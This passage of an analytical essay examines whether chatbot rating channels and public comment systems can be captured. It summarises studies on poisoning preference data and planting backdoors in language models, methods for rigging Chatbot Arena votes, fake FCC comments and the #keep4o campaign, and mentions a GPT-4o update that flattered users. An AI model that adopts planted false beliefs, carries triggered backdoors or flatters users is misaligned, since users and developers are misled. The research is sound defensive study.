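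In most of these experiments, the poisoned model also did about as well as a clean one on ordinary prompts, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would have seen little wrong. Fu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less vulnerable in others, so size does not reliably protect a model. They also found that helpfulness was much easier to damage than honesty or truthfulness. According to their fitted curves, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the planted mentions by a roughly constant factor. They take this as a warning about small amounts of poisoned data, although on a curve of that shape the smallest amounts add the fewest mentions.

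### An attacker with only prompts and votes

Most of these attackers could do things that a ChatGPT user cannot, such as writing the model's answers or searching the whole dataset for the best labels to reverse. Rando and Tramèr's annotator, who only writes prompts and chooses between answers, comes closest to an ordinary user. Hillel and colleagues at MIT asked what someone could achieve with only prompts and votes.

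Such an attacker can reward only what the model writes, and a model with no information about an animal will rarely describe its habits. The researchers therefore prompted the model to choose roughly at random between a true statement and a false one, and voted for the false one whenever it appeared. The false statement has to appear often enough to receive votes, but not every time, because then training couldn't make it more likely. The two models they attacked, each with 7 billion parameters, produced the false statement 47 percent and 68 percent of the time. GPT-5, a much stronger OpenAI model on which they tested only the prompt, produced it 43 percent of the time.

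They then simulated a developer's retraining. In the main experiments, the training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preference data. They trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers and doesn't need pairs, so it is a reasonable stand-in for training on clicks of a product's feedback buttons.

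The first false claim was that an invented animal exists. When forced to choose between the true statement and the false one, the model picked the false one 5 percent of the time before the attack and 51 percent afterwards. The figure was 65 percent when the attacker's prompts also included the question the researchers later asked. For false financial news, it was 81 percent after the attack. The models' scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

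Hillel and colleagues also varied the amount of honest feedback to test whether it would dilute the poisoned examples. With no poisoned examples, the model chose the false financial news 34 percent of the time, because small models often guess about such things. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, or about 1 percent of the data, it chose the false news 73 percent of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean ones did little to reduce it.

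They suspect that clean feedback has so little effect because it is about other topics. A rating of a cookery answer doesn't push the model towards or away from a claim about the stock market. Likewise, the 999,600 ratings that have nothing to do with raw milk don't affect what the model says about it. But the experiment had no equivalent of the 300 people who voted for the warning. It showed that irrelevant feedback doesn't dilute an attack, and it didn't test how well an attack works when honest users rate the same claim.

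A forced choice can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Guessing between two options produces the false one half the time, so 51 percent suggests that the model had stopped rejecting the invented animal, but is weak evidence that it had come to believe in it. Real users mostly ask open questions. When the researchers did the same, using training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with 10 to 40 percent of them poisoned, the false claims about the animal and the news almost disappeared and the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16 percent of the model's open answers contained the false claim. A developer is unlikely to receive feedback that is half hostile on every subject, but the raw-milk example shows how easily that could happen on one.

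Voters are hindered because they can only influence the model indirectly. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, as a corrupt employee might, the model repeated them in 93 percent of open answers.

The results for code were different. The attacker voted for programs that skip a standard security check when they connect to a website, and after training the model wrote such programs in 60 percent of its open answers. Hillel and colleagues argue that this is because it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to overwrite what it knows. If they are right, a model's values may be easier to attack this way than its factual knowledge. A model already knows how to flatter, refuse and leave out a warning, so an attacker would only have to use votes to make one of these more frequent. None of these studies tested that with votes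 alone, so it remains a guess.

The attack was also much weaker under DPO. With the same data, the model chose the false claim in 11 percent of forced choices and stated it in 5 percent of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, which is hard to accept because the KTO figures were 51 and 65 percent. A developer's choice of training method could therefore matter as much as the number of users giving feedback. The researchers tested only a handful of false claims and didn't test any commercial system, where safeguards they couldn't examine might have stopped the attack.

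### Counts, shares and contrast

Much larger experiments on other kinds of training data support the finding that numbers matter more than percentages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They hid documents in the training text that trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

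They found much the same in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to behave as an assistant. The poisoned examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones were needed. If the same were true of user ratings, attacking a chatbot would not get harder as it became more popular.

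This finding may not carry over fully, because Souly and colleagues gave their attacker control over the text that the model learns to imitate, while a vote only marks one of two texts as better. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) similarly describes the effect of preference data on the trained model as less direct, and harder to predict, than the effect of numerical rewards. Rando, who also worked on the Souly study, had earlier reached a different conclusion about RLHF with Tramèr. When they ran the last stage of training twice with 3 percent of the data poisoned, the model saw more poisoned prompts than in a single run at 5 percent, but the backdoor was weaker. They inferred that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the count. However, repeating prompts is not the same as adding new ones, and a proper test would vary the clean and hostile ratings separately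 in a full RLHF pipeline.

It is also unclear how long such damage lasts. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive the full training a commercial model receives before release. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack on a small image-and-text model remained effective through five passes over the data, but 8 percent of the data was poisoned in every pass. A developer that keeps old, poisoned ratings in its training set would be in a similar position, but replacing them with honest ones might gradually undo the attack.

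Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make an attack work. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, still answered everyone in English. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. Trained on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

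(The experiment relies on an odd phenomenon called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's habits from apparently unrelated output. But the researchers got similar results without it. For example, a model trained on old-fashioned bird names for Michael began to write like someone from the 19th century, and did so far more often once they added modern bird names for other users.)

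Their explanation is about contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes the habit to the task, and the habit doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the habit, which leaves the name as the only thing that can account for the difference. They offer a simple formula for the fraction L of the planted habit that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

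L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists tying the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

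This is far from showing that honest users strengthen hostile ones. The effect requires a trigger, clean data of the same kind as the poisoned data, and enough poisoned examples (about 500 for one of the two language models). When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the copy answered in English again. The experiments used small models and no human ratings. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on subliminal learning in which taking a quarter of the data from a clean source nearly eliminated the effect, so dilution sometimes works as people expect.

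Still, the result suggests that clean data can sometimes do harm. Suppose attackers rate milk answers dishonestly, but only in prompts that mention a certain dairy, while honest users rate other milk answers normally. The honest ratings might then provide the contrast the model needs to learn to treat that dairy differently. A developer who tested the suspicious ratings alone might find nothing wrong with them.

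### From small models to deployed chatbots

None of these experiments changed a deployed chatbot through its rating buttons. Souly and colleagues came closest in their fine-tuning experiments, where they planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the service that lets customers train their own versions. They uploaded complete examples rather than ratings, and the change affected only the version they had trained.

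Predicting what 250 votes would do to ChatGPT would require knowing how many people had rated the subject, how they had split, how the developer weighs ratings against other training signals, and which training method the developer uses. Developers rarely publish such details. Theory doesn't provide a prediction either. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) noted that earlier work on these attacks had been entirely experimental, and set out to study them mathematically from the attacker's side. There is no general threshold below which hostile feedback is known to be harmless, and the laboratory percentages can't serve as one because they depend heavily on the trigger, the model and the attacker's access.

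Some differences favour the developer. Researchers can train a model dozens of times and keep the attack that works best. A real attacker votes, waits perhaps months for the next major update, and then can't easily tell whether the votes had any effect. OpenAI's reward signals for correctness and safety would also count against a false claim about bacteria in milk. They would do less to stop a campaign for a more deferential tone, since there is no answer key for how much deference is right.

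Other differences favour the attacker. Rando and Tramèr warn that preference data, already hard to check when it comes from hired annotators, could become harder to check if developers automatically collect it from millions of untrusted users. A general-purpose chatbot will also cover many subjects on which very few people have rated its answers. And thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can help to change a deployed model, as it probably did in the GPT-4o update that made OpenAI's model flatter users.

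The laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to how often manipulation happens, but they do affect what a developer can infer from its ratings. The developer can't conclude from a total of a million ratings that the model's treatment of raw milk reflects the wishes of a million people, or even of the few hundred who rated it. To claim a mandate for dropping the warning, the developer would have to show how many different people rated such answers, how they divided, and how much the result would change if a few hundred of the votes were false.

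## Have public rating and comment channels been captured in practice?

A few hundred votes can change a model in some laboratory set-ups. Proving that a real channel has been captured requires showing that someone submitted false or organized input, that the input changed the total, and that the people who relied on the total decided differently as a result. An experiment on a copy of the data can show that a channel is vulnerable, but not that anyone has exploited it. Research on AI rating channels has mostly produced evidence of vulnerability. The best-documented fraud is in an older channel, the public comments that US agencies collect before they make a rule.

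### Who rated BlenderBot 3

In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, on a public website where people could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It later released conversations from US adults who had agreed to share them, and this dataset is one of the few public records of who gives a chatbot feedback. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 of these conversations, held from 5 August to 17 November 2022. Only 31 percent of users rated any replies, 19 percent of conversations contained a rating, and fewer than one reply in twenty was rated.

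About 30 percent of participants held what the researchers call adversarial conversations, in which people tried to trick the chatbot or sent it abuse. That figure depends on a cutoff that Xu and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". A classifier flagged individual messages, and the researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if more than 5 percent of its messages were flagged. In a conversation of average length, about 23 messages, two flags were enough.

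People also rated a smaller share of the chatbot's replies in hostile conversations, about 3.1 percent compared with 5.0 percent in ordinary ones. By the published figures, the hostile conversations contained 29 percent of the replies but only about a fifth of the ratings.

Much of the feedback from hostile users was probably genuine, as Xu and colleagues concluded. They paid independent reviewers to judge a sample of replies. In ordinary conversations, the reviewers approved of 92 percent of the replies that users had liked and 85 percent of those that nobody had rated. The chatbot did worse in hostile conversations, where the figures were 81 and 77 percent, but a thumbs-up there was still a sign of a better reply, though a weaker one. Ordinary disagreement was a bigger problem, since the reviewers approved of more than half the replies that users had marked as nonsensical.

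The data can't show whether anyone coordinated. The classifier sorted users by what they wrote to the chatbot, so it would have counted one person with five hundred accounts as five hundred ordinary users if the messages were polite. It would also have missed a group whose members chatted politely but had agreed on what ratings to give.

Developers of the large commercial chatbots rarely publish anything comparable. The leaderboard Chatbot Arena released about 140,000 of its votes in July 2025. *InterPol* (2026), a paper on identifying the site's anonymous models, used these votes for its simulations. The released data doesn't cover users who didn't vote, so it can't show what share of users take part.

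### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before learning which models wrote them. The votes determine a public ranking, in which a high place is valuable publicity, but they don't retrain any model by themselves.

The site's first protection is to hide the models' names, so that a cheat doesn't know which answer to vote for. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found two ways around it. The first was to ask "Who are you?", which identified the models they tested more than 90 percent of the time. But the reply usually revealed only the model's family, and the site discards votes on answers that contain a model's name.

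The second method was to look at word choice. Huang and colleagues sent the same prompts to 22 models, collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, and trained a simple classifier on the words in the answers. With well-chosen prompts, it identified the target model more than 95 percent of the time. Building the classifier cost about $440.

They then took some 1.7 million past votes and simulated an attacker who votes for or against one model whenever the classifier recognizes it.

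| Model | Change in rank | Votes cast | Conversations started |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to start so many conversations because the site picks models more or less at random, and the target model appears in only one or two percent of conversations. This attacker does nothing in the others.

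*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can raise a model's rank by voting in conversations that don't include it. Chatbot Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes together, so a model's score depends on the scores of the models it has been compared with. Suppose A, B and C have been compared in pairs, with 100 votes on each pair. B beat A by 55 to 45, and both beat C by 60 to 40, so B is first and A second. An attacker who wants A to win casts 19 votes for C over B. None involves A, but the best-fitting scores now put A narrowly first, because losing to a weak opponent lowers B's score more than A's.

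In the raw-milk example, ratings of poems and spreadsheets did not affect the result because the two milk answers had been compared only with each other. On a leaderboard, all the models are linked through shared opponents, so votes on one pair can also change the scores of other models.

In their main simulation, Min and colleagues added 20,000 votes. Voting only on pairs that included the target model raised it by an average of four places, and voting on every pair raised it by about ten. Voting on every pair still raised the target five or six places when none of the new votes included it. In a more realistic test, with 25 models, hidden names and other people voting at the same time, an attacker with the site's full voting history raised the target by an average of five places, and one who could see only the published scores raised it by an average of three.

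The summary of Min and colleagues' paper mentions success with "hundreds" of votes, far fewer than the 20,000 in the main experiments. Their counts also don't match those of Huang and colleagues, because they count every conversation as a vote, while Huang and colleagues count only conversations in which the attacker recognized the target. A small gain in rank therefore takes hundreds to a few thousand well-targeted votes, with a lot of waiting between them.

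The weakness remained after both papers were published. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested similar strategies on about 100,000 public votes on 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 false votes often moved a model up two or three places, and up to 10,000 moved some by as many as 20. Models near the top were harder to move, partly because they had already taken part in more comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues trace the problem to the Borda count, the voting rule that Bradley-Terry scores in effect follow. The rule gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it, and social choice theorists have long known that it is easy to manipulate.

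Fleisig and colleagues also found two ways to manipulate the ranking without false votes. A developer can enter copies of a model that usually loses to the developer's own model but beats its competitors. A model's supporters can also write all their prompts in a language it handles unusually well, then vote honestly for the better answer. Checking for fake accounts would not catch either method, because every voter can be a distinct person giving a sincere opinion.

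Even without manipulation, first place can depend on very few people. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes work at MIT and IBM in which removing two votes out of 57,477 changed the top-ranked model. In both votes, the leader had lost to a much weaker model. Nobody suggested these votes were fraudulent, and an attacker can't delete other people's votes. But a lead that depends on two unusual votes is poor evidence of what a large public prefers.

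### Defences and missing victims

Both groups warned the site's operators in 2024, months before publishing. The operators already limited how often people could vote, blocked bots and looked for malicious users. They worked with Huang and colleagues on further measures, including logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software.

Such measures mainly make cheating more expensive. Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

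cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × price per action) + cost of the classifier

With no defences, the attacker needs only one free account and pays only the $440 for the classifier. Moving Gemini from second place to first takes 45,000 conversations, so if the site allows 100 per account, the attacker needs 450 accounts. If the site also rejects previously used prompts, the attacker must train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, which brings the total to roughly $99,000.

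The site can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. An attacker can avoid detection by voting in line with the published ranking whenever the target isn't involved. The operators could publish a slightly wrong ranking and catch whoever copies it, but this would mislead honest readers. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that were improbable given past results, and their best attacks still moved the target up six or seven places. Huang and colleagues concede that nobody can completely stop an attacker who pays enough real people to vote.

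The researchers ran all these attacks offline and deliberately left the real ranking alone. *InterPol* likewise presents its simulations as measuring how much identification helps an attacker, not what rigging the live site would take. In a note to the paper by Huang and colleagues, the operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. An anonymous forum user claimed to have moved the ranking to win bets, but the operators disputed this and outsiders can't check it.

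In the best-known accusation against Chatbot Arena, critics argued in 2025 that the site favoured some developers by letting them test models privately before release and by showing their models to users more often, which gave them more data. The accusation involves no false votes. The Decoder reported that the operators rejected the findings. The fairness of the site's own rules is therefore disputed. There is strong evidence that people could rig the site, but no public proof that a voting campaign has captured it.

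### Eighteen million fake comments

The evidence of fraud is much stronger for a US government docket. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The proposal received more than 22 million public comments. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

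| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Companies working for Broadband for America, an industry group | Over 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old student in California | Over 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unidentified | Over 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Broadband for America paid $4.2 million for its campaign, or about 50 cents a comment. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that the group hired six companies that were supposed to recruit real supporters with rewards such as gift cards. Instead, the companies attached the names of real consumers to comments those people had never agreed to. One company used personal data that thieves had stolen and posted online. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though it criticized the campaign's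 organizers for ignoring warning signs. Three of the hired companies agreed to pay $4.4 million.

The student worked alone, using software and false names, so his comments are the simplest kind of Sybil attack. The industry's comments are harder to classify because the names often belonged to real, distinct people. They would have passed a check that each commenter existed, so exposing the problem would have required asking the people themselves.

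This was proven manipulation on a vast scale, and it changed the totals, but it is less clear whether it changed the decision. The FCC repealed the rules even though fake comments against repeal outnumbered fake comments for it by about 800,000.

The industry group may not have needed a majority. According to internal documents that Arbel quotes, it wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. A decision-maker who already favours a change can point to millions of supporters even if none of them influenced the decision. An AI developer could use aggregate feedback the same way. If it wants to loosen a refusal for commercial reasons, it can cite an inflated count of thumbs-down ratings and present the decision as something users asked for. The manipulation would then affect how the public sees the change, even if it didn't affect the change itself.

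The day before the FCC voted, the attorneys general of 18 states asked for a delay until investigators could look into the fake comments, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *18 Attorneys General Cite Huge Amount of Fake Comments*. Pennsylvania's attorney general said the fakes were undermining the legitimacy of the process. That objection applies even if the fakes didn't change the result, because someone can reasonably refuse to accept a procedure in which others impersonated them.

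### Why agencies don't count comments as votes

US agencies don't have to treat public comments as votes, which may have limited the damage the fakes did. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that proposes a rule must invite "data, views, or arguments" and consider the relevant material it receives. Courts also expect it to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue. So 50,000 identical letters may raise only one issue and require no more of a response than one letter from an engineer who points out that a rule would make boilers explode.

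The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed the problem soon after the New York report. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of comment, which some agencies have received together in a single rulemaking. Mass comments come from large numbers of people, often with the same text. Computer-generated comments are written by software. Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who didn't submit them.

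ACUS welcomes wide participation and does not object to mass comments in themselves. It suggests that agencies use software to group identical comments, and says they may display a single example as long as the reported total counts every copy. It recommends labeling computer-generated comments and checking that commenters are human. It also says people should be able to have comments falsely submitted under their names removed or made anonymous.

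An agency may rely on a comment it knows was written by software or submitted under a false name, as long as it discloses this in the final rule. That makes sense if comments are evidence, since a sound calculation about boilers is sound whoever submitted it, but it would not make sense for votes, which count only if the voter is entitled to cast them. ACUS warns that computer-generated and falsely attributed comments are likely to be less informative, particularly when the supposed author claims first-hand knowledge.

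The law requires agencies to invite "views", among other things, and ACUS expressly takes no position on whether agencies should give weight to how many people support each side. An agency may therefore treat a large number of letters as a sign of public feeling, but the count doesn't bind it. It must also publish its reasons, which people can challenge in court. In Coyne's terms, comments are evidence that an agency has a duty to respond to. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer usually contains no argument and creates no such duty, so once someone has inflated the count, the developer has little else to consider.

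### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

A more recent case comes closer to capture, though it shows how hard capture is to prove. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules imposing new fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The district's staff expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The board usually gets a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing this one through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

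The details come from a Los Angeles Times investigation, which appears in Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The district's security staff had become suspicious and contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. The district correctly said that it had too few responses to reach a definite conclusion, since five people who chose to reply can't show what share of 20,000 emails was false.

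It isn't clear what the AI did either. CiviClick advertises software that helps people write individual letters instead of identical ones. This would make a campaign harder to recognize and would defeat the grouping software that ACUS recommends. But the company didn't answer the newspaper's questions. Its chief executive had said elsewhere that the campaign contacted more than half a million people in the region. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran it, said it had helped constituents speak up about the cost of the rules, but he didn't say who had paid him.

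People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The vote was close enough that two members changing sides would have reversed the result. But the headline's "swayed" is stronger than the evidence supports. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting objected to the cost. Some or all of the seven members who voted no may have done so for those reasons.

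Canary Media reported that environmental and health groups wanted an official investigation, and CleanTechnica (2026) reported in March that California lawmakers had asked the state's attorney general for one. A similar campaign used another AI-equipped platform, Speak4, to target the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator.

The Los Angeles campaign probably mixed real opponents who agreed to send a message with people who had not agreed to anything. A developer could face the same mixture if the raw-milk association hired a firm to collect ratings. Some of the thumbs-down ratings would express real opinions and others would be fabricated, and the total would not show how many there were of each.

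### The rating buttons of commercial chatbots

None of these is a confirmed case of a coordinated campaign changing a major commercial model through its rating buttons. BlenderBot 3 had many hostile users, but it was a research system and there is no sign of a campaign in the data. The flattering GPT-4o update involved no known campaign either. The users who later organized under the hashtag #keep4o did campaign, but in public posts.

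The lack of a confirmed case is strong evidence against a successful campaign only if such a campaign would probably come to light. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a campaign has changed a given model. Hearing of no such case should lower that estimate to about 9 percent if the public would hear about 90 percent of successful campaigns, but only to about 47 percent if the public would hear about 10 percent of them.

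For rating buttons, the true figure is probably closer to the second. FCC comments were public and carried names, so people could search for their own names and complain. The New York Attorney General could also obtain internal documents from the companies involved, and even then the report came out more than three years after the vote. Chatbot ratings are private, so nobody can check whether a stranger has pressed thumbs-down in their name, and outside researchers can't search the ratings for suspicious patterns. The developer can, but it may not recognize a careful campaign and has little to gain from announcing one.

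There are also reasons to think such campaigns are rare. Someone who rigs a leaderboard can watch the ranking change, and the broadband industry knew which FCC decision it wanted to influence and roughly when it would be made. Someone who rates a chatbot's responses sees no total and has no announced decision to target. A company with $4.2 million to spend on influencing public opinion would probably get more for its money elsewhere.

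So the silence isn't evidence that anyone has captured ChatGPT's feedback, and a critic who makes that accusation needs some. But a developer who claims a mandate from the ratings is also claiming that they came from distinct people who meant them. The fact that nobody has caught a cheat doesn't support that claim, because only the developer can see the records. The developer could publish what Meta published about BlenderBot 3, along with the number of accounts behind the ratings on a disputed subject and the number of ratings it discarded as suspicious.

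## Is coordination a defect in itself?

Suppose the developer's published records show that 250 of the votes against the raw-milk warning came from members of the producers' association. Each member is a real person with one account, and the association asked for the votes in a public newsletter. Political parties tell their supporters how to vote, unions hold votes among their members, and petitioners collect signatures from strangers. Few people think those votes or signatures should be ignored for that reason alone. So the developer needs a better reason to discard the 250 votes than that the members acted together.

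### Rousseau's case against factions

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave such a reason in *The Social Contract* (1762). In book II, chapter 3, he distinguishes the general will, which concerns the common interest, from the will of all, which is only the sum of what people want for themselves. He thinks the general will is what remains once opposing private wishes cancel out, and that this works best when well-informed citizens decide without communicating, because their many small differences can then cancel.

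Factions disrupt this cancelling. A faction's will is general for its members but particular for the state, so in effect there are only as many voters as there are associations. If one faction outgrows all the others, its private opinion prevails. Rousseau would prefer to have no factions, but where they exist, he advises having as many as possible and keeping them from becoming unequal.

In *Rousseau's General Will*, Grofman and Feld (1988) explain Rousseau's reasoning with a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. They treat a vote as a judgment about the common good, which can be right or wrong. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is right more often than any one of them. Suppose 105 people choose between two answers, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right.

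| How the 105 people vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Everyone judges alone | 98% |
| 21 groups of five, each copying one member | 83% |
| Five groups of 21, each copying one member | 68% |
| One group of at least 53, copying one member | 60% |

The figures support Rousseau's advice, since many small factions do less damage than a few large ones. But the damage comes from copying. If the members of each of the five groups of 21 first vote among themselves and then all follow the result, the final majority is right about 96 percent of the time. The members coordinate as tightly as before, but each group now uses what all its members know.

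The calculation also applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria. How often a chatbot should repeat a warning about the bacteria to someone who has already heard it is partly a matter of what people want, and 250 members who want fewer warnings still count as 250 people, even if they all got the idea from one newsletter. In Coyne's terms, copying weakens ratings as evidence about facts but doesn't reduce whatever authority the raters had.

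Rousseau wanted citizens to judge independently what was good for everyone. People who use rating buttons do rate independently, without seeing anyone else's ratings, but a thumbs-up records only that one person liked one answer. By his definition, the total would be a will of all, meaning a sum of private preferences, even if nobody campaigned.

### How scattered people are heard

Pluralists, who see competition between organized groups as a normal part of democracy, worry less about factions. In *Federalist No. 10* (1787), James Madison agreed that factions were dangerous but thought abolishing them would mean abolishing liberty. He hoped that a large republic would contain so many factions that none could easily dominate.

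Alexis de Tocqueville made the more positive argument in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He wrote that citizens of a democracy are equal and individually weak, so they can do little unless they learn to join together. When he heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly pledged to give up spirits, he at first thought it was a joke. Later he understood why they had pledged together and in public. He thought that in France the same 100,000 people would each have written separately to the government.

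The argument applies to AI feedback too. Suppose an update changes the layout of a chatbot's answers in a way that confuses the screen readers blind people use. Each blind user can press thumbs-down, but the developer will see only a few thousand unexplained complaints among many millions of ratings. If these users organize, they can tell the developer that they all have the same problem and how to fix it.

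Pluralism has a weakness, though, that Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake, because people in a large group can leave the work to someone else. Milk producers, for example, are likely to organize long before parents whose children drink milk. A developer that listens only to organized groups may therefore never hear from the other side.

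### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best-documented campaign by chatbot users concerned GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter users. On 7 August, it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Lai (2026) recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* that thousands of people were protesting within hours. Many used the hashtag #keep4o. Some had built their working methods around the model, and others thought of it as a friend.

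OpenAI gave way almost at once. Altman announced that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could choose GPT-4o again, and admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. He said OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep old models. Some of the anger was about the new system that decided which version of GPT-5 should answer. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many people blamed this system, and OpenAI said it had fixed faults in it.

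OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying users. In September, users noticed that ChatGPT was passing some emotional conversations to a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o, and the head of ChatGPT confirmed it. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

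That percentage is hard to turn into a number of people because OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the base. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The #keep4o movement objected in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that OpenAI was counting some 800 million users, most of whom had no access to the model. On that base, 0.1 percent would be 800,000 people. The campaign was right that the base matters. If one user in twenty had been able to choose GPT-4o, for instance, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with a choice.

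The campaign threatened mass cancellations, but OpenAI retired the model on schedule. By October 2026 a petition to keep it had 23,930 signatures, according to *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (roughly, "Eight months after its removal, the GPT-4o rescue is still going"), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Supporters first asked for the model back, then asked OpenAI to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and then asked it at least not to delete them. IT之家 reported no reply from OpenAI.

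Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or similar practical purposes. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28 percent of them.

Lai also found that 52 percent of posts using words such as "forced" made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such words, so Lai calls the pattern suggestive. The campaign's press release cited the study as proof that the revolt was mathematically predictable, and said that users whose agency is violated are twice as likely to join the resistance. The study can't show either claim, because it compared posts rather than people, and every post already carried the campaign's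 hashtag.

A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, August 2026), covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, made between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42 percent called for access to GPT-4o. So a good part of the campaign was about how the company makes decisions. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts, and has so far published only partial checks of its work. One check compared the categories it assigned to users' reasons in 200 posts with the judgments of other models and one human.

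Both researchers say that people who post under a hashtag may not represent other users. Neither tried to find out how many of the accounts were fake.

### Being heeded and holding a mandate

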